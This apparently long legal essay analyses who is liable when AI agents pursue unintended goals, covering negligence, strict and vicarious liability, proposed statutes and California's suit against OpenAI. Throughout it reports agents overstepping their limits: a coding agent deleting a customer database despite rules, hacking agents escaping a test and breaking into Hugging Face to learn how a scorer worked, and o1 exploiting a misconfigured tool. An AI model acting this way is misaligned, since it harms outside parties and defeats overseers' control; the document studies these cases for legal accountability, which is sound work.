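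A company could use this rule to argue that a goal nobody chose must be the agent's own, so the agent was on a frolic. If courts agreed, the company would escape liability whenever its agent pursued an unintended goal. A victim could reply that the company can never escape liability this way, because an agent has no private life and its goals come from its training and instructions.

Courts could avoid both extremes by looking at how the harmful act relates to the assigned work. Like the bus driver, an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut to finish its task is still doing the task. An agent that is meant to repair a web page, but uses the customer's credit card to rent more computing power for itself, has departed much further from its assigned work.

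Even in the credit card case, there is a good reason to hold the company liable. If it isn't liable, the agent's victims have nobody else to sue, except perhaps another company further up the supply chain. The supermarket's employees, by contrast, could still sue the auditor, whom a criminal court had already sentenced to eight years in prison.

#### Applying the employee test

The PocketOS agent deleted the database while trying to clear an obstacle in its assigned task. A human engineer who did this would have been acting in the course of employment, even though the rules forbade it. If PocketOS counts as the employer, the rental businesses could try to hold it vicariously liable, but they would have to show that they could have sued a human engineer for the same mistake. Their losses were mainly financial, so they would probably do better relying on their contracts with PocketOS.

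PocketOS cannot sue itself, so to recover from Cursor it would have to argue that the agent was still working for Cursor, like a worker lent to another company. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its operator, who injured someone. The authority remained liable because it still controlled how he operated the crane. PocketOS chose the agent's task, but Cursor designed how the agent handled commands. The comparison is therefore plausible, though no court has accepted it for a coding agent.

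In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI is the only possible employer. It could argue that the agents' job was to attack the programs in its test, and that they entered Hugging Face's systems for a purpose of their own. Hugging Face would probably win this point. A human security tester who broke into another company to find out how an exam was marked might well be acting for private ends, such as a promotion, but the agents had no careers, and OpenAI had set the score as their target. American law also tends to release an employer only if the employee did not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes.

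Hugging Face would still have to show that the break-in would have been a legal wrong if people had done it. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court rejected Intel's claim over unwanted emails that had not damaged its computers or stopped them from working properly. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, which gives it a stronger case than Intel had.

### The agent as a dangerous activity

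In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless but still had to pay. The judges held that someone who keeps a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril".

The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) suggests that lawyers could use this principle when an AI system gets out of a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer or network. That argument would probably fail in England today, because in *Transco v Stockport* (2003) the House of Lords confined the principle to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land that damage someone else's land or interests in it.

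American law is more promising. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Blasting with dynamite qualifies, but driving is too common to qualify, regardless of how many deaths it causes.

The PocketOS deletion fails this test. Businesses routinely use coding agents, and a simple confirmation step would probably have prevented the loss. The damage was also to data, and American courts disagree about whether that counts as physical harm.

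Hugging Face has a better argument, since few companies test such capable hacking agents with reduced safeguards. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, uses the break-in to argue that advanced AI poses a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Porcaro also cites a July 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute that a model had tried to breach the institute's own systems during a hacking test to find answers to an impossible task. Similar incidents at two organisations suggest that the OpenAI escape was not a freak accident.

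It does not show that reasonable care would have failed, because both organisations might have needed better isolation. The same question decided *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was sufficient. OpenAI could make the same argument about its agents, though it would be odd for the company to avoid strict liability by pointing out that better precautions would have worked.

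The Conversation suggests that companies' own warnings could help claimants, and mentions the many pages on extraordinary risks in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Such a filing is useful evidence that the company knew about a danger, but weaker evidence that a particular activity is abnormally dangerous, because companies list risks broadly in these documents to protect themselves from investor lawsuits.

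#### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes extending this law to advanced AI. Training and deploying systems that developers cannot reliably predict or control would count as abnormally dangerous, and developers would be strictly liable for harm resulting from that danger. Negligence law would still govern ordinary accidents, as it does when a truck carrying dynamite runs someone over without exploding.

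That still leaves disasters too large for any company to pay for. Weil would charge companies for the risk of such a disaster in advance, by adding punitive damages when a flaw that could cause one causes a smaller accident. In one example, an AI system struggles to recruit people for a drug trial, so it deceives and coerces them, and some fall ill. The developer can afford to compensate them. But its system deceives and coerces people to complete a task, and the developer was lucky that this flaw came to light in such a limited way. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

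The developer in the earlier example has $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion disaster. With basic safety measures, the chance of disaster is 1%, so the expected loss is $2 billion. But the company can lose only its $5 billion, so its own share of the expected loss is $50 million and it can ignore the other $1.95 billion.

Now suppose the same flaw causes an average of ten small accidents, and courts add $195 million in punitive damages to each. The company now expects to pay the missing $1.95 billion. Comprehensive safety costs $200 million and cuts the chance of disaster to 0.1%. If small accidents fall in the same proportion, the company can expect just one. Apart from compensation for the small accidents themselves, its total expected cost falls from $2.01 billion to $400 million:

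- $200 million for the safety measures
- $195 million in punitive damages
- $5 million as its share of a disaster

Under ordinary strict liability, this company would have chosen basic safety. Weil's proposal therefore solves the bankruptcy problem Ramakrishnan describes, at least on these figures. But it works only if the measures that reduce small accidents also reduce the risk of disaster. If a developer can block a few familiar tricks and leave the agent's underlying goal in place, it will pay less without making a disaster any less likely. The award also depends on estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance were 0.01% instead of 1%, an award of $195 million would be 100 times too high.

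The United States Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be valid. If a small accident caused $5 million in harm, an extra award of $195 million would be 39 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Weil's supporters could answer that the award puts a price on risk rather than punishing harm to others, but they might need a statute, and perhaps a different name for the payment. English courts allow punitive awards only in a few narrow categories of case, so England would almost certainly need legislation.

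The Hugging Face break-in is close to the kind of accident Weil has in mind. The break-in did limited damage, but it showed that the agents could escape and attack other companies for days. The PocketOS deletion is a much weaker reason for an extra award, because an agent misidentifying a storage volume is little evidence of a coming catastrophe.

### The agent as an animal

English law divides animals into dangerous and ordinary species. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable for the damage it does, however careful the keeper was. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe.

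The animal's motive is irrelevant to liability. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), decided under similar older rules, a small dog frightened a tame circus elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a performer inside. The circus had to pay, although the elephant meant no harm. The judge remarked that if someone found an escaped tiger on their bed and had a heart attack, it would not matter how amiable the tiger's intentions were. The same approach is useful for AI agents because people could argue about their motives for years.

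For an ordinary species, such as dogs or horses, the victim has to prove more:

- The animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
- That likelihood came from a characteristic unusual for the species, or usual only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper knew about the characteristic.

In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), several frightened horses broke out of their field onto a main road, and one collided with a car. The keepers had not been careless, but the House of Lords held them liable because horses commonly bolt when badly frightened and the keepers knew this.

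Coding agents are more like horses than tigers, because people use them every day and most do no damage. A claimant could apply *Mirvahedy* to PocketOS by arguing that these agents sometimes take drastic steps when something blocks their task, and that their makers know it. But the rule applies to the animal's keeper, meaning whoever owns or possesses it. PocketOS was running the agent in its own systems, while Cursor and Anthropic controlled the software. If PocketOS is the keeper, the rule does not help it.

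The Hugging Face agents are more like tigers, whose keeper is liable for harm they do if they escape, whatever precautions the keeper took. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards and confined them while testing their ability to attack software, and they escaped. OpenAI was also the only party that could count as their keeper.

A court could not apply the Animals Act to software, so this comparison is mainly useful to legislators. They could make developers strictly liable for a class of especially capable agents, and liable for ordinary agents only once the developers know of a dangerous tendency. The rule for ordinary agents would discourage developers from looking for such tendencies, as negligence law can, so it would work better if outside testers looked for them.

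### Laws and bills that move this way

California already has a modest version of this rule. Under Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that its agents caused the harm autonomously.

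However, AB 316 does not create a new claim, so the plaintiff still needs another legal basis, such as negligence or a defective product. The defendant keeps its other defences and may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company that took reasonable care can still defeat a negligence claim.

In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's proposed Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, goes much further. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that third parties could sue AI developers more easily, which would matter a great deal to a victim like Hugging Face. Trahan's news release, which Targeted News Service carried on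 7 October 2026, calls the text a "discussion draft", which members of Congress use to collect comments before they introduce a bill.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As 葉 reported in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, it would create both criminal and civil liability:

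- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

The developer's part of the bill therefore keeps a reasonableness test, and "should have known" is also a standard of carelessness, so this part is closer to negligence with criminal penalties than to strict liability. Its standard is also easier to meet than the one Hawley first described. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that the bill would target "reckless design". OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents might be able to hack, because it was testing whether they could. A case under the bill would therefore depend on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. The bill would help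 PocketOS little, because it is doubtful that an agent is hacking when it uses its customer's key to delete that customer's data.

Reports conflict on whether the bill has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced it. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they planned to introduce it. The bill is not law, and like the AI LEAD Act it would have to start again in the new Congress in January.

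At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers, but only for serious physical injury or death connected with an AI cyber incident. That limit would make the proposal easier to pass, but it would exclude both the PocketOS and Hugging Face cases. LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting people sue under the hacking law for other losses.

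The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing law would work better than new rules. But Eastland also found few precedents on who pays for the damage when an agent goes rogue. Weil, quoted by Stanciuc from the same Bloomberg report, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person were responsible for it, yet nobody would be liable today. This warning is fair for agents that damage only data or finances, but too strong for driverless cars, where product liability works well.

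### Where agency law fits badly

Agency law governs people, such as estate agents, who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses this law and economic theory about delegation to describe what can go wrong with AI agents. An agent may have information that its principal lacks, misjudge how much authority it has, act disloyally or pass the work to others.

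In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not say which methods are acceptable, whether the agent must report back or whether it may use other agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives a smaller example of the same problem, in which a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected.

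The legal definition of agency fits software poorly. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the principal and the agent must both consent to the relationship, and the agent must act under the principal's control. Software cannot consent in any ordinary legal sense, and companies often buy software agents because they don't want to control each step.

Kolt is mainly concerned that the usual ways of keeping human agents honest may not work for AI agents. A principal can pay a human agent a commission, check the agent's work, or sue or dismiss an agent who cheats. But a salary or the threat of prison has no obvious effect on an AI agent. Its decisions may be impossible to interpret, and it works too fast and on too large a scale for ordinary supervision. During the Hugging Face attack, the agents exchanged far more messages than a human manager could have read.

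This is a serious problem for a company that hopes to manage its agents like employees, but a weaker objection to making that company pay. Vicarious liability gives an employer a reason to change the work, buy better controls or stop using the employee for dangerous jobs, even if the employee doesn't fear punishment. A company can do all of these with software. Kolt also argues that making agents visible and supporting liability requires new technical and legal infrastructure. The need for visibility is hard to dispute, because even strict liability doesn't help a victim who can't find out whose agent caused the harm.

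### Sanctioning the agents themselves

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law will eventually have to act on AI agents directly because pressure on humans will not always be enough. In their view, agents make many decisions no human reviews and pursue goals that differ from their users'. If a penalty gets in the way of an agent's goal, a capable agent should avoid the conduct that leads to it, whether or not the agent is conscious.

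A penalty has to reach the right agent, which is difficult when software can copy itself, split up and disappear. The article therefore proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be a defendant. Each of its official actions would need a secure digital certificate linking the action to the A-corp and its human owners.

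Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop stable goals over time. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so those in charge of an A-corp would try to share control only with agents that had the same goals. Badly run A-corps would waste their resources and fail. Those that survived would have resources to lose, so the threat of damages would give them a reason to obey the law.

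The certificates are the most useful part of the proposal. Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it, and reliable identification could have saved several days. But a certificate identifies only agents that use it. The OpenAI agents worked through another company's customer application and took credentials that weren't theirs. They would have had no reason to sign their requests. Hugging Face could reject all unsigned requests, but it would then have to exclude many ordinary visitors or persuade everyone to adopt the system.

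Punishing the agents would have been less useful. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and the agent had no savings or long-term business to lose. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to do well in a test. Taking money from them would have deterred them only if money helped with that goal and they expected to be caught. The proposal fits a long-running agent that manages a business much better than an agent that exists for one task.

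Victims could also be worse off. Under the proposal, human owners could be held responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. If they had been careful, an injured person might have a claim only against an A-corp with very little money, and an AI developer could create thousands of such corporations in an afternoon. Businesses have used thinly funded corporations to limit their liability before. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi hit a pedestrian in New York. The owner had divided the business among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance, and the state's highest court held that the pedestrian's complaint did not give enough reason to make the owner pay personally.

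A government could require each A-corp to hold enough money to cover the damage it might do, but that would bring back much of the human liability that the A-corp was meant to supplement. The A-corp makes more sense as an addition to company liability than as a replacement for it.

### Useful products and small companies

In the coding agent example, most customers would still use the agent under strict liability, despite the usual objection that it will keep useful products off the market. Customers gain an average of $500 per run, and paying outsiders for the remaining losses would cost only $40 of that. The runs customers gave up would mostly be ones worth little to them.

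The objection is stronger when a product also benefits people who don't pay for it, or when companies have to pay for harm they did not cause. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping-cough vaccine drove manufacturers out of the American market, although later research did not support many of the claims of brain damage. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose. This history is good evidence that liability can endanger a valuable product, and a reason to insist on proof of causation, which strict liability still requires.

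In a related argument in the Arizona State Law Journal, Pearson (2026) says the law should shield end users from negligence claims because AI models are so complex and unpredictable, and because doing so would encourage development. This would be fair to someone who gave an agent an ordinary instruction and could not have known what it would do. It is much harder to justify for a business that ignored warnings or gave an agent powerful credentials it didn't need. Shielding users would also make it more important for victims to have a claim against the developer.

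Another objection is that only large firms could afford strict liability. A $2 million claim would take a fifth of the value of a $10 million start-up but barely affect a company worth $5 billion. The large company can also spread the cost over more customers and has probably negotiated cheaper insurance.

But strict liability can also favour small firms, in a less desirable way. A start-up with $1 million can risk a $100 million accident and lose only the $1 million, while a larger competitor would have to pay the full amount. Negligence favours large companies, because they can pay for the expert witnesses and paperwork that help to prove they were careful.

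Legislators could protect most small firms by applying strict liability only to particular activities, such as developing agents that can break into well-defended networks. Few start-ups do this, and one that does can harm as many strangers as a large company can. Small deployers need more protection. If vicarious liability applied to every business that used an agent, PocketOS might have to compensate its rental customers first and then try to recover the money from much larger suppliers, under contracts those suppliers wrote.

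## Whether anyone could have foreseen the harmful goal

If PocketOS tried to recover its losses from its suppliers, they would probably reply that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Any company can say this when its product pursues an unintended goal, because nobody chose the goal. This defense is much stronger under some legal rules than under others.

The argument that nobody could have foreseen the harmful goal helps a defendant most in negligence cases, which depend on whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of that kind. A company need not guard against a danger that no reasonable company would have expected, and even a careless company is liable only for foreseeable kinds of harm. American law on design defects also refers to foreseeable risks. European producers have a narrower defense, since they must prove that nobody could have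 discovered the defect. An American judge deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous would look for a foreseeable risk in the activity as a whole, such as testing hacking agents with reduced safeguards. The judge would not need to consider which goals the agents might develop.

The UK's traffic infraction rule does not depend on foreseeability. A driverless car that crosses the stop line at a red light commits an infraction even if no engineer could have predicted it, and its developer is still accountable to the regulator.

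### The exact act and the kind of harm

In negligence claims, courts usually require the claimant to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, but the way it came about can be a complete surprise. Nobody could have predicted in June 2026 that about 700 agents would attack Hugging Face, many of them to learn how a scorer worked. If victims had to prove that somebody should have predicted such details, almost no negligence claim over an unintended goal would succeed.

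In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, the vapour exploded, and he was severely burned. The House of Lords allowed his claim because it was foreseeable that a child would burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

*The Wagon Mound* (1961) shows a limit to the rule. A ship spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding set it alight and damaged a wharf. The company in charge of the ship should have expected the oil to foul the wharf. But on the evidence at trial, it could not have known the oil would burn on water, so it did not have to pay for the fire damage.

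Courts can also disagree about what counts as the same kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a factory worker knocked a lid into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the lid reacted chemically with the liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a man nearby. The Court of Appeal held that the factory was not liable. This decision is hard to reconcile with the case of the boy in Edinburgh, whose claim succeeded even though the explosion was unexpected.

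So a lot depends on how a court describes what happened.

| Case | The exact event | The kind of harm | Too general to be useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | The car enters one junction just after red and hits this pedestrian | A car learns to break a traffic rule that its simulator does not penalise, and hits someone | AI may behave unexpectedly |
| PocketOS | The agent finds a key in an unrelated file and deletes a volume that also holds the backups | An agent with broad access destroys data while clearing an obstacle | AI may behave unexpectedly |
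| Hugging Face | Agents enter Hugging Face's servers to learn about a scorer | Hacking agents get out of a test and break into outsiders' computers | AI may behave unexpectedly |

The descriptions in the third column are the most useful because a company can act on them. It can check the rules its simulator leaves out, withhold powerful access keys, or isolate the test better. The only precaution that follows from "AI may behave unexpectedly" is not building the product.

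In American law, the Restatement (Third) of Torts limits a careless person's liability to harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. If an adult hands a child a loaded gun and the child drops it on someone's toe, the adult is not liable for the injury, because handing over the gun was careless due to the risk that it would go off.

American courts may also consider whether harm to the victim was foreseeable. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway staff pushed a passenger onto a moving train and dislodged his parcel, which turned out to contain fireworks. The explosion knocked over scales, which injured a woman much further along the platform. New York's highest court rejected her claim because nobody could have expected that pushing the man would endanger her. OpenAI could similarly argue that it could not have foreseen harm to Hugging Face, which had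 no part in the test. But an agent that reaches the internet can attack any connected computer, and a website where researchers share AI datasets is a fairly obvious place to look for the answers to an AI test.

### Whether the agent's choice breaks the chain

A careless defendant can avoid liability for harm if an unexpected later event was its real cause. Lawyers say that such an event "breaks the chain of causation". If a driverless car bruises a pedestrian, and a stranger stabs the pedestrian on the way home, the car's developer pays for the bruise but not the stab wound.

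A free and deliberate human act is most likely to break the chain of causation, so a developer might argue that its agent made a similar choice. The PocketOS agent had rules against destructive commands and ignored them. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before continuing.

There are two good answers to the claim that an AI system's own actions break the chain of causation. The simpler one is that software is a product, and what a product does is part of the harm the claimant complains about. When a car's brakes fail, for example, the failure does not break the chain. *Holding AI Accountable*, a 2024 article by the law professor Anat Lior, includes a version of this argument, that AI agents have "no frolics to engage in" because their human creators coded their purposes into them. This describes modern agents poorly, since their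 goals emerge partly from training. But developers also do the training, so the conclusion still holds.

The other answer works even if a court treats the agent like a person. A deliberate act does not break the chain of causation if the defendant should have guarded against that act. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven young offenders escaped from an island camp while the officers in charge were asleep, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable for what the boys did, because the officers should have expected them to try to escape by boat. Similarly, OpenAI was confining agents that it knew could break into things.

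*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) is even closer to reward hacking. A Los Angeles radio station offered a cash prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers racing each other to him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station had not asked anyone to speed, but California's highest court upheld the verdict against it because it was foreseeable that young listeners competing to arrive first would ignore road safety. The station had rewarded a measurable result without accounting for the danger to other people, much as the driverless car's developer did with its scoring rule.

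Claimants will not always win on foreseeability. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a fire that vandals started in an empty cinema spread to neighbouring buildings. The owner was not liable, mainly because it did not know that people had been breaking in and lighting fires. A developer with no warning that its agents took forbidden shortcuts would have a similar defence.

Under strict liability, a company may be liable for harm even when it results from someone else's unforeseeable act. In *Empress Car Company v National Rivers Authority* (1998), a stranger opened an unlocked tap on a company's diesel tank, and the fuel ran into a river. The House of Lords upheld the company's pollution conviction. The company would have escaped liability only if the stranger's act had been extraordinary, and vandalism is ordinary, whether or not this company could have foreseen it. Later judges have confined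 this reasoning largely to pollution, so it might not extend to AI.

#### The Californian statute

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through AB 316, bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy but still allows evidence about foreseeability. TechNet, which represents technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared losing that evidence and told legislators that courts might exclude anything about how an AI system behaved, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). A later analysis by the California Legislature (2025) notes that amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence.

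Courts will have to distinguish the banned argument from a closely related one that is still allowed. OpenAI could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected the agents to escape, and it would use what the agents chose to do as part of its evidence. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The committee knew of no defendant who had ever won with the banned argument, so the statute is mostly a precaution.

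### Whether AI is too unpredictable for tort law

A broader objection is that a foreseeability test cannot work for AI at all. Developers often say that they cannot know how a system reached a harmful decision. Matthew Scherer raised the problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), with the example of a program that found signs of breast cancer in tissue that pathologists had largely overlooked. People value such systems for finding solutions that humans would not expect. Scherer warned that if courts treat harmful surprises as unforeseeable, victims may receive no compensation.

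Lior rejects this objection. Lior thinks misuse and malfunctions fit easily into existing law, but unintended goals, which Lior calls alignment failures, are harder to fit because experts can predict that some will arise but rarely which ones. Lior therefore proposes describing the harm in general terms. Companies know that the problem is inherent in the technology and sell it anyway, so it seems fair to hold them responsible when it causes harm. The law already allows a general description, because the Restatement leaves the level of detail to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts.

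Lior also argues that if courts demand more detail, companies will use the alignment problem to avoid liability altogether. That is a reason to want liability, but it doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen a particular harm. If the harm is described so generally that every surprise fits, foreseeability no longer rules out any claim, and negligence loses one of its main limits. One of Lior's examples, a thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the whole earth, is too general in this way. A court could hardly rely on it to decide whether Cursor should have expected an agent to delete a database.

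Published tests and earlier incidents are better evidence of foreseeability because they are more specific. OpenAI's 2024 report on its o1 model described a hacking test with a broken target. The model searched the network, found a badly configured management tool and used it to get the hidden data another way. The Hugging Face attack also began with hacking tasks that agents could not complete as designed. The main difference is that o1 stayed inside OpenAI's test system and attacked no outsiders.

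There was also a warning nine months before the PocketOS deletion. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, another coding company, deleted a customer's live database while under the customer's instructions to change nothing. The incident received wide news coverage, so a company selling coding agents could not easily claim afterward that such a deletion was unimaginable.

### California's case against OpenAI

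California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 may lead to the first major ruling on these questions. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

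Just after calling the attack foreseeable, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". OpenAI's lawyers will probably quote the two statements together. They are consistent if the first refers to the kind of harm and the second to the exact act, just as a zookeeper can foresee that an escaped tiger may hurt someone without being able to predict where it will go.

#### The two claims

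Bonta's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California courts do not generally require proof that the company meant to cause harm or was careless. But a practice is "unlawful" only if it breaks another law, and that law may require knowledge or intent. Bonta could avoid this difficulty with the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, because that allegation depends on what OpenAI said and did, not on whether it could have predicted the attack.

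The second claim is public nuisance. The state must show that OpenAI helped create a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, and that the interference affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. A blocked road or a polluted river is a typical example. This is difficult for Bonta to show because the attack is over and its main victim was one private company. He therefore relies on the allegation that OpenAI's tests still threaten any computer connected to the internet.

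California courts have applied public nuisance to dangerous products before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was harmful. The companies had to pay towards removing it. The case helps Bonta, but if the court applied the same standard to OpenAI, the state would have to prove that the company actually knew of the danger, not just that the danger was foreseeable. Courts in other states have been more sceptical. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend public nuisance to the sale of opioid painkillers.

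#### What the state wants

California wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained improperly, give up related profits, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

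The size of the penalty depends on how the judge counts violations. If the judge counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Penalties for misleading statements could be far larger. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh. The total was so high because the company had sent out so many misleading documents.

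None of this would compensate Hugging Face for its rebuilt machines. To recover damages, a victim must prove a personal loss and show that the defendant caused it. The state does not need to have lost anything, and a judge will probably decide its claims without a jury. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in the same court, is a more typical victim's case, alleging product defects and negligence and demanding a jury. A state can combine the two approaches. Florida's suit over ChatGPT includes claims of public nuisance, negligence and strict liability, and asks for damages, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Hugging Face could also bring its own public nuisance claim in California if it proved a special injury.

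#### The 80 incidents

According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

These numbers are weaker evidence of foreseeability than they look. Only incidents that OpenAI knew about, or should have noticed, before the July attack can show what it should have expected. If OpenAI found 70 of them in a review after the attack, those 70 mainly show that its monitoring was poor. The strength of the evidence also depends on what OpenAI counted as losing control, since an agent that opened a forbidden web page is much less of a warning than one that broke into a server. The difference between 80 and 27 is more relevant to the claim that OpenAI misled the public.

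#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said that OpenAI had cooperated constructively with the attorney general, Rob Bonta, who disputes this. Johnson (2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*) quotes the allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

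Pusateri's main point could hurt OpenAI, because if every major lab had identified the problem before July, a reasonable developer would have expected it. The point is more useful for arguing that OpenAI was no less careful than its competitors. Johnson reports some support for that argument. METR has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written prompts to restrain them. A court could still decide that the whole industry was careless.

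The case is at an early stage, and the reply above is a press statement, not a formal defence. Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

A private suit over the same attack makes a claim that is harder to prove. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group alleges OpenAI's staff caused the unauthorised access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding the truth. Knowledge will be difficult to prove if the staff really did not connect the attack with their own test until 20 July. The group might still show that the staff should have expected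 something like the attack.

### What evidence would settle the question

Claimants often allege that a harm was predictable. In a case about ChatGPT, Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) calls the harm "the predictable result" of deliberate design choices. To prove such an allegation, the claimant needs records from before the harm that show what the company knew or could easily have found out.

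For the driverless car, the best evidence would be the scoring rule and the simulator's code, because an engineer who read both could have worked out that late entries would score well. Passengers' complaints and any tests at real junctions would also help. For PocketOS, the claimant would want Cursor's and Anthropic's records of earlier deletions, including reports from other customers. For Hugging Face, the most valuable evidence would be the rates of cheating during training, the logs of earlier escapes, and any staff warnings and managers' replies to them. OpenAI has already published some of the training evidence, but a court could order it to hand over much more.

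A developer can also produce evidence in its favour. If it gives an agent 3,000 realistic opportunities to take a forbidden shortcut and the agent takes none, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. This would help to show that the developer looked for the danger and found no sign of it. But if customers put the agent in 50,000 similar situations a year, a rate just below 1 in 1,000 would still cause almost 50 incidents a year. The test is also weak evidence if the agent could tell it was being tested.

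### Whether later defendants will be easier to sue

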